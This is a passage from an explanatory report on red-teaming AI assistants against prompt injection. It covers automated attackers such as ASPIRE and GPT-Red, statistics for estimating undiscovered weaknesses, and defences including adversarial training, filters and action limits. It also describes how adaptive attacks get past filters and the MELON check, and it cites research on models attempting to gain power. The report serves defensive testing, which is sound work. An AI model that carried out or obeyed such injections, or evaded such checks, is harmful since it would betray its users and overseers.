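| Follow up promising results only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

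The expert that followed up known leads had a higher success rate than the other expert but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. It could work only on ideas from an initial inspection of the assistant, so it had little opportunity to discover anything else. Choosing between the two by success rate alone would have favored the expert that missed more vulnerabilities. The combined search did best on both measures, although some of its lead in vulnerabilities may come from running more tests, since each expert normally proposes up to eight per round and two can propose up to sixteen.

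The same difference appears when He and colleagues add defences. Of the three they tried, PI-Guard, a model that looks for injections, reduced the success rate most. But MELON, which reruns the task with the user's request hidden to see which actions don't depend on it, removed more vulnerabilities. It cut the total from 96 to 78, while PI-Guard cut it to 84. Each of ASPIRE's six methods still succeeded in at least one case against every defence.

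The engineers probably need to make fewer repairs than the count of 96 suggests. If an assistant trusts any instruction in a calendar, that one flaw can produce a separate vulnerability for every harmful action it allows. The count also can't be compared with AutoPI's, because ASPIRE divides its attacks into six methods and AutoPI uses 34 techniques.

He and colleagues also show where their search found nothing. ASPIRE attacked successfully through all 27 places where an outsider could plant text, but it exploited only 52 of the 90 tools that could change something, such as a file or a payment. The other 38 may be safe, or exploiting them may take a longer sequence of steps than ASPIRE managed. He and colleagues don't treat a failed attack as proof of security, and their map records failed and untested routes separately. An engineer can use such a map to choose the next tests, but couldn't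 choose them from a single success rate.

### What no failures in 10,000 trials means

A list can't help with failures that nobody has thought of. Statistics can say something about them, provided that the future resembles the test.

Suppose the company gives its assistant 10,000 randomly chosen requests and sees no harmful action. If each request has probability *p* of causing one, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about three in 10,000. At any higher rate it would be below 5%, so statisticians call three in 10,000 the 95% upper limit. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/*n*.

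At 100 million uses a day, an upper limit of three failures in 10,000 uses equals 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be anywhere from zero to about 30,000, and finding no failures in the test is no reason to favour the top of that range. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the company would need 300 million trials without a failure, which would cost $15 million at five cents each. If the grader misses one failure in ten, the limit rises by about a ninth, to 33,000 failures a day.

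If the company's 10,000 trials are 100 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, however, *n* is only 100. The company can then say that fewer than about 3% of scenarios like these would break within 100 attempts, a bound 100 times higher than three in 10,000.

### Learning from discoveries made only once

The rarest failures found in a test can help estimate what it missed. Suppose a red team sorts 500 successful attacks by technique, and ten techniques appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack will use a technique the team hasn't seen is then about 10/500, or 2%.

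This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It works because one of the 500 successes, set aside at random, can stand in for the next discovery. That success would be new to the team only if its technique doesn't appear among the other 499, which is true of exactly ten of the 500.

The estimate helps a team decide when to stop. If it is 2%, the next 50 successes should reveal about one new technique. If each success takes an hour to find and check, finding that technique would take about 50 hours, and the team can ask whether that time would be better spent on another product.

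The team can't work out how many techniques remain from the Good–Turing estimate alone, because the 2% could belong to one unseen technique or be spread across 200 very rare ones. Ecologists often estimate the smallest likely number of unseen species by squaring the number of species seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. If five techniques appeared exactly twice, this gives 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 unseen techniques. There could be many more that are too rare to have shown up in the tests.

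The result also depends on what the team counts as a technique. If it sorts the 500 successes into six broad categories, each category will probably appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If it counts every difference in wording as a new technique, each of the 500 will appear once and the estimate will be 100%. The team should choose its categories before it sees the results, preferably so that attacks in the same category need the same fix.

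### From rainforests to software

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will find some species many times, others once and many not at all. The same happens with a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. Each input is like an insect, and the path it takes through the software is like its species.

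Before Böhme's work, a security researcher who had run a fuzzer for a week without finding a vulnerability had no good way to estimate the remaining risk. Böhme proposed measuring it by the chance that the next input will make the program do something new. Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs and found no vulnerability, but 50 paths through the program have appeared only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is about 50 in a million. If a vulnerability would always show up as a new path, the chance that the next input reveals one can't be higher than that.

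Böhme hypothesised that the rare behaviours already found carry information about the even rarer ones still missing. To test this, he ran a widely used fuzzer, AFL, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This held even though AFL violates an assumption of the ecologists' formulas by building new inputs from earlier ones that did something interesting, instead of choosing them at random.

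The method needs care with a language model, because an AI system can fail while doing something it has done thousands of times. For example, an assistant uses the same tool to send a contract to a colleague or to a stranger. If the team sorts its runs only by the tools the assistant used, sending the contract to a stranger will look like familiar behaviour. The team therefore has to include the harmful result when it defines a kind of behaviour.

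The same calculation can estimate how often users will meet a defect that nobody has discovered. If a company simulates a million everyday requests and sees five kinds of failure once each, about five in a million future requests should produce a kind of failure it has not seen. At 100 million requests a day, users would meet undiscovered defects about 500 times a day.

### What two teams can learn from their overlap

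A company can also estimate the number of unseen weaknesses by having two teams test the same product separately. Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the weaknesses, then its 30 are 30% of the total, so there are about 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves about 42 unseen.

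Biologists use this method to count fish. They mark some, release them and see how many fish in the next catch have marks. The formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap, which here gives 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 weaknesses. Because the overlap is only 12, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 75 to 145.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. The second assumption is nearly always wrong, and the error makes a product look safer than it is. Suppose a product has 20 easy weaknesses, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 180 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team will find about 36 weaknesses, and about 18 of those will be found by both. The formula gives a total of 36 × 36 / 18 = 72, but the product has 200. Together the teams will have found about 54 different weaknesses, so the company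 would expect about 18 more when there are about 146.

Teams that share training, tools or a list of standard attacks will find the same weaknesses even more often, which lowers the estimate further. But if one team tests only the chat window and the other only email, their findings will barely overlap, and the formula will produce a huge and meaningless total. It is probably best to give two teams with different backgrounds the same product and goals, and to keep them from talking to each other until both have finished.

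Damianakis and Psounis's results show another limit. AutoPI's sweep succeeded with 31 techniques and its three rivals with 28, with 25 in common. The formula gives 31 × 28 / 25, or about 35, which is close to the 34 on the list. This match doesn't show that the list is complete, because the labels all came from it. If the attackers had used a 35th technique, there would have been no label for it.

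### Forecasting failures before they happen

The limit from a clean test counts every harmless answer equally. But some are closer to failure than others, and a forecaster can use those differences.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer, even when that answer never appears. If the harmful answer is a specific sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to its words. For broader kinds of harm, they can estimate it by asking the same question many times. They then forecast how bad the worst question in a much larger set will be by applying extreme value theory, the mathematics engineers use to predict rare floods, to the most dangerous test questions.

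In an invented example with 1,000 questions, the hundredth most dangerous question has a one in 100,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the tenth most dangerous has a one in 10,000 chance, and the most dangerous has a one in 100 chance. Each time the questions become ten times rarer, the number of zeros halves, from eight to four to two. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 questions will have a one in 10 chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 will have about a one in 3 chance.

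Asking each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. The company could have reported a perfect score and then, after use grew a hundredfold, encountered a question that the model answers harmfully a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against results from larger sets of questions. They tested several kinds of behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts by a model to gain power. The forecasts remained useful for sets up to a thousand times larger than the ones used to make them. An ordinary success rate can't be extrapolated nearly that far, but a company with 100 million uses a day would still need a test set of about 100,000 questions to forecast a day's use within that limit.

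The forecast also relies on two assumptions that a small test can't confirm. The first is that the pattern among the worst questions continues beyond the range anyone has checked. The second is that users' questions come from the same mixture as the test questions.

### When an adversary chooses the next input

All these estimates assume that future inputs will resemble past ones. This is reasonable for ordinary users if the company draws its test requests from real use, but not for adversaries, who look for inputs that the test left out.

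Suppose one request in a million makes the assistant leak a file every time it is sent. A random test of 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including such a request, so the company will almost certainly see no failures and calculate an upper limit of three in 10,000. That limit is correct for ordinary users, whose actual failure rate is far lower. But an adversary who discovers the request can send it 1,000 times and succeed every time. The limit doesn't cover this case because it estimates how often people trigger the weakness by accident.

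Experiments by He and colleagues show how much two testers' results can differ. They let a general-purpose attacker agent probe Gemini 3.7 Flash and revise its attacks. Its success rate on AgentDojo was 0.0%, and two published attack programs reached at most 0.7%. ASPIRE reached 52.4% against the same model. A company using only the general-purpose attacker could have run thousands of trials, applied the 3/*n* rule and arrived at a very low upper limit.

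Some of this difference arises because the published programs could change only the text of an attack on a fixed task, whereas ASPIRE also wrote the user's request. In one kind of test, the user asks the assistant to review a calendar and handle any follow-ups, and the attack is a false follow-up in the calendar. An assistant that acts on it has arguably done what the user asked, but the company would still be wrong to ignore the result, because real users make requests like this and an attacker can wait for one.

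Böhme's success with AFL doesn't answer the objection. AFL adapts to what it finds, but it keeps following the same rules, so its past results are some guide to its future ones. An adversary, though, may be a different person with a different method. The comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash shows the same problem with a single technique, since the general attacker's results would have given no reason to forecast a 64% failure rate.

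A team with a Good–Turing estimate of 2% can conclude only that the same attacker, used in the same way on the same version, will rarely find a new technique. That is a good reason to stop using that attacker, but the low estimate may also reflect the attacker's limited range of techniques. If an automated attacker gets 500 successes by repeatedly rewording the same three techniques, none will appear only once, and the estimate will be zero.

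A company can find out which explanation is right by bringing in a new team. If 15 of the team's first 50 successful attacks use unfamiliar techniques, the rate is 30%, and the earlier 2% reflected the previous attacker's habits. The company should not show the new team the previous attacker's results, because the team may copy them.

High estimates are more trustworthy than low ones. If two capable teams with the same goals have so little overlap in their findings that dozens of weaknesses probably remain, the company has good reason to delay the release or remove some of the assistant's permissions. A clever adversary might find even more weaknesses, which strengthens the case for caution when the estimate is high and is a reason to doubt an estimate close to zero.

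Any limit on what anyone could find has to come from the product's design, not from a calculation of this kind. If the assistant has no tool that can send a file and its answers can't carry data out of the company, no wording will get the contract to a stranger. Damianakis and Psounis make a similar point about CaMeL, a system whose design resists injected text, so rewriting the attack can't test it. The red team then has to look for mistakes in how the system was built, such as a channel that everyone believed was closed.

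## Fixing the weaknesses that were found

Each time an attack succeeds in a test, someone has to check the result and fix the weakness behind it. Automated attackers can find weaknesses much faster than engineers can check and fix them, so a company has to decide which to fix first and how to fix each one.

### From a list of attacks to a list of causes

Engineers triage, or sort, the findings in five steps. They reproduce each attack, group it with others that have the same cause, rank the causes by harm, assign each cause to someone who can fix it, and retest the product after the fix.

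Reproducing an attack takes more than a few tries. If an attack works one time in ten, an engineer who runs it five times has a 59% chance of seeing it fail every time and may wrongly close the case. With 30 runs, that chance falls to about 4%.

Grouping findings by cause often determines whether the engineers can keep up. Suppose the red team reports 60 findings a week on an email assistant and the engineers can repair 40, at an hour each. The backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. But if an average of five findings share a cause, the engineers have only 12 causes a week to repair. Sorting the 60 findings at five minutes each takes five hours, which leaves 35 hours for repairs, or almost three hours per cause. If a typical cause takes five hours to repair, the engineers can repair only seven a week, and the backlog still grows.

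Similar wording is a poor guide to whether attacks share a cause. Two emails with no words in common may both work because the assistant obeys text in calendar invitations, while two nearly identical emails may get data out through different channels. Engineers can check whether a group of attacks shares a cause by fixing the supposed cause and rerunning every attack in the group. Any attack that still works probably belongs in a different group.

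The ranking should depend on how often an attack works, what it does, how many people it could reach and how much help it needs from the victim. An email that makes an AI system send a confidential contract to a stranger in 2% of attempts is more urgent than one that makes its summaries rude in 60%.

Who fixes a weakness depends on which part of the product they can change. A company that built its assistant on another company's model usually can't retrain that model. It can report the problem to the provider, but in the meantime it has to change its own filters or permissions.

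A retest needs enough runs to detect a failed repair. An attack that worked 5% of the time before the repair would still have about a 5% chance of failing 60 times in a row if the repair had done nothing. The team should also try reworded versions of the attack, in case the repair blocked only the original wording, and some ordinary requests, in case the repair broke something else.

### Three repairs for one attack

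If a stranger's email makthe assistant send out a contract, engineers could train the model on such attacks paired with the correct response, so that it summarises the email and ignores the instruction. This is called adversarial training. They could also add a filter, a separate program that looks for attacks in what the model reads or for suspicious actions in what it produces. Or they could limit what the assistant may read or do, so that it can't send the contract even when the email misleads it.

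*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared examples of all three on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that carried out office and banking tasks. PIPETTE is the group's own training method, and the group is different from the one that built ASPIRE. The middle column of figures gives the share of attacked tasks in which the assistant still did what the user wanted.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed with no attack |
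|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| CaMeL (limits on actions) | 1.7% | 37.0% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

The filters did not reduce the assistant's performance on clean tasks here, but they made it much less useful under attack. When they flag a message, they discard all of it, including the facts the user asked for. An adversary could exploit this by adding a crude injection to messages he wants the assistant to ignore. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, PromptGuard did reduce the share of clean tasks completed, from 40.2% to 32.0%.

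All the attacks in this comparison came from fixed collections, which makes every defence look stronger than it would against an attacker who adapts.

### Training on the attacks

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5 is an early, well-documented case of adversarial training in a major product. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how the team wrote varied conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email, then used automated attacks to insert text that made Gemini leak private information. To get correct responses, the team added a warning to the prompt, ran the model again and kept the answers that completed the user's request without leaking anything. It then trained Gemini on these examples.

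Attacks tuned against Gemini 2.0, tested in a set of 1,799 prompts, succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then used automated methods to tune new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The strongest method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, succeeded 94.6% of the time in a test involving a calendar. They say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had not tested these new attacks.

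The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. With email, the same attacker's success rate fell from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% on Gemini 2.5, but with the calendar it fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The training did carry over to the calendar against a different attacker, which builds strings of odd-looking text. Its success rate there fell from 98.6% to zero. So training can protect a model against one kind of attack in a new setting while barely protecting it against another.

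More capable models were not always harder to attack, either. Shi and colleagues had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that those better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

Researchers disagree about how much adversarial training reduces a model's usefulness. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss, and point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as other top models on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard result is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't compare the same model with and without the training. With Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues saw a large loss. The model completed 40.2% of clean tasks before training and between 15.5% and 29.9% after standard training on attacks from two existing programs. They suspect some of their trained models became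 too cautious and gave up whenever harmless material contained something that sounded like an order. A small model may also have less spare capacity than Gemini.

### When more attacks produce a weaker defence

The opening experiment in *PIPETTE* tests the intuitive idea that it is best to train on as many successful attacks as possible. It ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on the same 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.8% of the tasks at least once and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.4% and produced 4,282.

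The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that were absent from the training data. Two of these could make about 250 attempts per task and learn from each one. The most successful of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection in 27.5%.

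They repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, and with a simpler training method in which the model imitates recorded examples of correct behaviour.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
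| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks. Even the gap between 11 and 19 would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two copies were equally robust and the tasks were independent samples. The more robust copy in that comparison also completed fewer clean tasks, 53 out of 97 compared with 59, so it may have resisted some attacks by doing less. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but much weaker evidence that the larger collection did any harm.

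He and colleagues think the extra attacks added little because they repeated the same few strategies on more tasks. OpenAI also encountered this problem, known as mode collapse, when training GPT-Red. PISmith and RL-Hammer are both designed to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that it could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

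To test their explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the assistant, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to a list of recurring strategies, such as pretending that the user's task is finished. A grader then scored how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its list should explain more of these attacks over time. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run.

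This supports the idea that later attacks added little variety. But both attackers stalled, so it doesn't fully explain why one collection trained a better defence than the other. He and colleagues accept that narrow coverage may not be the only cause, and they haven't checked the grader against human judgement.

One remedy is to reward the attacker for new strategies. If *E* is the score for how well the current list of strategies explains an attack, a successful attack earns a bonus of 1 − *E*. A successful attack with *E* = 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with *E* = 0.2 earns 0.8. Failed attacks earn no bonus, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense. The program regularly adds new strategies to the list and keeps the old ones, which stops the attacker from returning to an earlier trick.

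The resulting collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and training on it produced the best defence. The worst-case hijacking rate fell to 20% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with imitation. Adding more attacks evidently doesn't weaken the defence when they also add variety.

He and colleagues also changed the defender's training. Before each action, the model checks whether the material it has just read contains an instruction, and whether the action it plans serves the user's request. Training also scores the individual words the model writes. The software compares how likely the model would be to write each word if told to ignore the attack with how likely it would be if told to obey it. This shows which part of a long answer went wrong, which a single score for the whole task can't do.

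With the complete method, adaptive attackers hijacked between 0% and 10% of the tasks on the three models tested. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger attacker's success rate fell from 70% before training to 5% after. But these results come from the same 40 tasks, and the attacker was a small model with about 250 attempts per task. He et al. expect that an attacker with a larger budget might hijack more tasks.

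### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. The results below are OpenAI's own, reported by Wallace and colleagues.

| Test | How familiar it was to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning in a user's message | A type of attack that GPT-Red had developed | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%) |
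| Strong attacks, and datasets left out of training | Same attacker, but stronger attacks or new kinds of task | Resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking in scenarios from the Gray Swan contest | Same attacker, new scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same contest | New attacks and scenarios | None succeeded |

GPT-5.6 resisted familiar attacks better than many of those OpenAI had held back from training. For one test, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it left out whole datasets and all tasks where the model works as a coding agent. If such difficult attacks used to succeed nearly every time, cutting their success rate to half or less is still a considerable improvement, but customers shouldn't assume that the 95.9% figure applies to attacks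 in general.

The figure of less than 4% is the success rate per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed in about a third of scenarios. OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards around the model, so attacks on the finished product might succeed less often. But GPT-5.6 had trained to resist this attacker's methods, and a different attacker might do better.

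The perfect score against human attacks is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI replayed old attacks that nobody had revised for GPT-5.6. (The grader recorded one success, but a human check found that this was a grading error.) Other companies' models also do well on this test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

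To find out whether such models had really solved the problem, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a stronger attacker, made up of several teams of AI agents that search together for a successful attack. Each team starts with its own strategy, and the agents can share notes and see the best attempts so far. The researchers ran the attacker on 100 artificial scenarios in which it tries to make the assistant take an unrelated action, such as recording someone's vital signs when it is supposed to be booking a tutor.

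Gemini 4 Argon withstood this attacker in 87% of the scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries, but in only 66% when it had its full budget. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the safeguards outside the model, and most of the actions the attacker sought were harmless. A model might obey a stranger's harmless request but refuse to steal a passport number, so these rates may overstate the danger of serious attacks. The researchers chose harmless actions to measure whether a model follows the right person's instructions, rather than whether it detects a crime. They also point out that an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful result, such as a ransomware attack made by listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals.

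### Filters and attackers who adapt

Filters are quicker to install than a retrained model, and a company can put one around a model it doesn't control. But they share the basic weakness of adversarial training, because they also have to recognise the attack.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, four of which were filters. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The search could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider normally couldn't. Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary business. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for tracking rescheduled meetings. A filter strict enough to block that message would also block many genuine ones.

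The other eight defences did no better. Three relied on instructions in the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of these, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three others used adversarial training. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, which the search raised to 96%.

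The remaining two relied on a secret test. One of these was MELON, which compares the assistant's actions with those in a rerun where the user's request is hidden. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% of the time with that information, which let it write attacks that did nothing during the rerun.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them. Although this compares a large group of people with a single program, it suggests that automated attacks alone are not enough to retest a repair.

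*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on defences for AI agents. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the researchers tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable.

An adaptive attack can also do worse than an old one. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three attackers, and in 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks tuned on the undefended model worked better than attacks tuned on the defended one. They suspect some defences give the attacker confusing feedback without stopping the strongest attacks, so a retest should include the old attacks as well as new ones.

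### Raising the price of an attack

A defence that researchers can break may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, and did not study how hard it was to break. They accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. Shi and colleagues argue more broadly that several layers of defence can force an adversary to use more resources or to switch to methods that are easier to detect.

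As with the cost of probing, whether this deters anyone depends on the amounts involved. Shi and colleagues could develop a highly successful attack against an unprotected Gemini 2.0 for less than $10. Suppose a criminal sends such an attack to 1,000 people and earns $1 from each success. If a defence cuts the success rate from 99.8% to 53.6%, as training did in the email test, he earns $536 instead of $998, which is still a large profit. If the defence raised the cost of development to $2,000, he would lose money even if every attempt succeeded. But someone who expects to steal one company's contract and sell it for $50,000 would pay either price.

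An attack that works on everybody takes little work per victim, because the criminal has to develop it only once. A defence that forces him to develop a new attack for each victim can therefore stop a mass campaign, even if it never stops a determined attacker with a single target.

Layers of defense can also work better together than alone. Shi and colleagues combined the trained Gemini 2.5 with a simple warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, the strongest attack succeeded 6.2% of the time against the combination, compared with 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without the warning and 10.8% against the older Gemini 2.0 with it. Most of the benefit in this test seems to have come from the warning, which takes almost no effort to add. But the warning would also hinder users who want to share private information with someone,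 and Shi and colleagues think it might do worse against more complex attacks.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works by restricting the assistant's actions. Training and filters make an email less likely to mislead the assistant, while restrictions limit the harm if one does.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. In a design like CaMeL, one model reads only this request and writes a plan to fetch the messages, summarise them and show the summary to the user. A second model reads the messages but has no tools. The stranger's email can affect what the second model writes, but it can't add a step to the plan, and the plan has no step that sends anything. The contract therefore isn't sent, even if the email uses a trick that nobody has discovered, because the safeguard doesn't depend on recognising the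 attack.

Simpler limits work on the same principle. The company could let the assistant draft messages but not send them, allow it to write only to addresses that the user has typed, or keep it out of the contracts folder unless the user mentions a contract. It can make these changes without access to the model, and each one protects against every finding that depends on the permission it removes. If 25 of the week's 60 findings end with a message to an unknown address, one rule about recipients could deal with all 25.

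Writing the plan in advance makes some useful work impossible. The user can no longer say "do whatever the landlord asks in his email", because the plan would depend on what the email says. The assistant also can't reply to a new customer whose address appears only in a message, or forward an invoice to whichever department the supplier names. These are some of the jobs people most want an assistant to do. He et al. found that CaMeL only slightly reduced the share of clean tasks completed on Qwen3-4B, from 61.9% to 57.7%, but the drop could be much larger for a company whose customers often delegate whole errands.

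Asking the user to approve risky actions lets the assistant complete some tasks that blocking would prevent. Suppose someone makes 100 requests a week and 15 of them depend on instructions in an email. Blocking those 15 would make the assistant useless for them, whereas asking for approval would interrupt the user 15 times. If the assistant asked about all 100, the user would probably soon approve them without reading. The approval message has to show the actual recipient and attachment, because a summary written by a misled model may hide them.

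Limits on actions do not prevent other harms. A stranger's email could still add a false claim to the summary that the bank has changed its phone number. In the AutoPI example, where the user wants an article summary sent to Alice, an attacker may still be able to add the phishing link to the summary, because the plan allows the message and Alice is the right recipient. A limit also fails if the engineers overlook a channel, as Microsoft did with the Teams service in EchoLeak.

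Limits need the same adaptive tests as other defences. In He and colleagues' comparison, fixed attacks succeeded against CaMeL 1.7% of the time, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether such systems would withstand a strong attacker who knows their rules. The paper proposes testing whether an attacker can make untrusted text appear to come from a trusted source, talk the user into approving a harmful action, or get data out through a side channel. It also proposes measuring how often a defence asks for the user's approval and how much ordinary work the assistant can still do, so that a system can't score well by blocking everything.

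## Finding and handling weaknesses after release

Test results apply to one version of a product, and the product starts to change soon after release. The provider updates the model, developers connect new tools, and users' mailboxes fill with material that no tester saw. Attackers also learn new methods. If someone publishes a trick that hijacks one company's assistant, another company's unchanged assistant may become easier to attack.

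### When to test again

Seven kinds of event should prompt a new test.

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the old one | Past attacks, plus a fresh search by an automated attacker |
| New developer's instructions or filter settings | Past attacks and ordinary requests |
| A new tool, data source or permission | Every path the addition creates, including paths from older sources |
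| A change to a component that several products share | The channels through which data can leave each product |
| A repair | The original attack, reworded versions and ordinary requests |
| A published attack on a similar product | The same attack, adapted to this product |
| An unexplained rise in complaints or unusual tool use | The feature concerned |

TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws across its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, after it began using a more capable AI model to find them. The article also describes a test by 1Password researchers in which 49.3% of the AI-written patches left open at least one way to exploit the flaw, and another 20.1% fixed the flaw but changed how the application behaved.

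Most teams can't repeat a full test after every event, so they keep a regression set, a small collection of past attacks that a program reruns after each change. Running 200 attacks ten times each costs $100 at five cents a run. If a change has reopened a flaw and an attack now works 20% of the time, ten runs have an 89% chance of at least one success. If the attack works only 2% of the time, that chance falls to 18%, so the most harmful attacks are worth running more than ten times.

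A clean result shows that these particular attacks have probably not started working again. It is weak evidence about new ones, as Li and colleagues found when they compared old collections with newly generated attacks. An old attack can also fail because the new model reacts differently to its exact wording, while the underlying weakness remains. The team should therefore record why each past attack succeeded and have an automated attacker write a few new versions after every model change. It should also keep the regression set out of the model's training data, because a model trained on those texts may pass by recognising them.

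### Where new findings come from

Live logs record what the assistant read and which tools it used. They are most useful when an attack produces an unusual action, such as sending an attachment to an address nobody in the company has written to before. Users notice other things, such as a reply they never asked for, but they seldom know the cause, and they can't report a data leak they didn't notice.

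Independent researchers can explain a problem that a complaint only reports, and they can give steps for reproducing the attack. They also choose their own targets, so they may test a feature that the company considered a low priority. Some report to intermediaries instead of the company. 0DIN, a Mozilla programme, pays for reports of flaws in AI products from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It pays $5,000 to $15,000 for an attack that makes an application run unauthorised commands or code.

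Other companies' findings matter because an attack that works on one model often works on others, as the Gray Swan contest showed. A company that hears about such an attack early can test its own product against it before adversaries do.

### What the bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws privately. Unlike a time-limited contest, it can catch weaknesses that later changes to the system introduce. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bounties that cover AI products, but their public programmes exclude most jailbreaks.

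| Company | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private campaigns only | Yes, if it harms a user and works at least half the time | $172,000 for security flaws, with bonuses; $7,500 for safety reports |
| Anthropic | Separate programme, by application | Not named in the public rules | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Google | No | Yes, if it changes a victim's account or leaks data | $30,000, with bonuses |
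| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | No | Yes, if it affects someone other than the attacker | $30,000 |

OpenAI runs separate bounties for security and safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) lists the security payments, which OpenAI increased in November. The safety bounty opened in March and accepts reports of misuse that isn't a conventional security flaw, including ways to evade account bans (OpenAI, 2026). Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives its maximum payment as $7,500. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered accepted applicants $25,000 for the first jailbreak prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions without triggering moderation.

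OpenAI's requirement that an injection work at least 50% of the time keeps reviewers from spending time on flukes, but it excludes some serious attacks. An email that hijacks the assistant in 30% of cases would compromise about 300 of every 1,000 people whose assistants read it. It is also hard to tell from a few runs whether an attack meets the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten runs.

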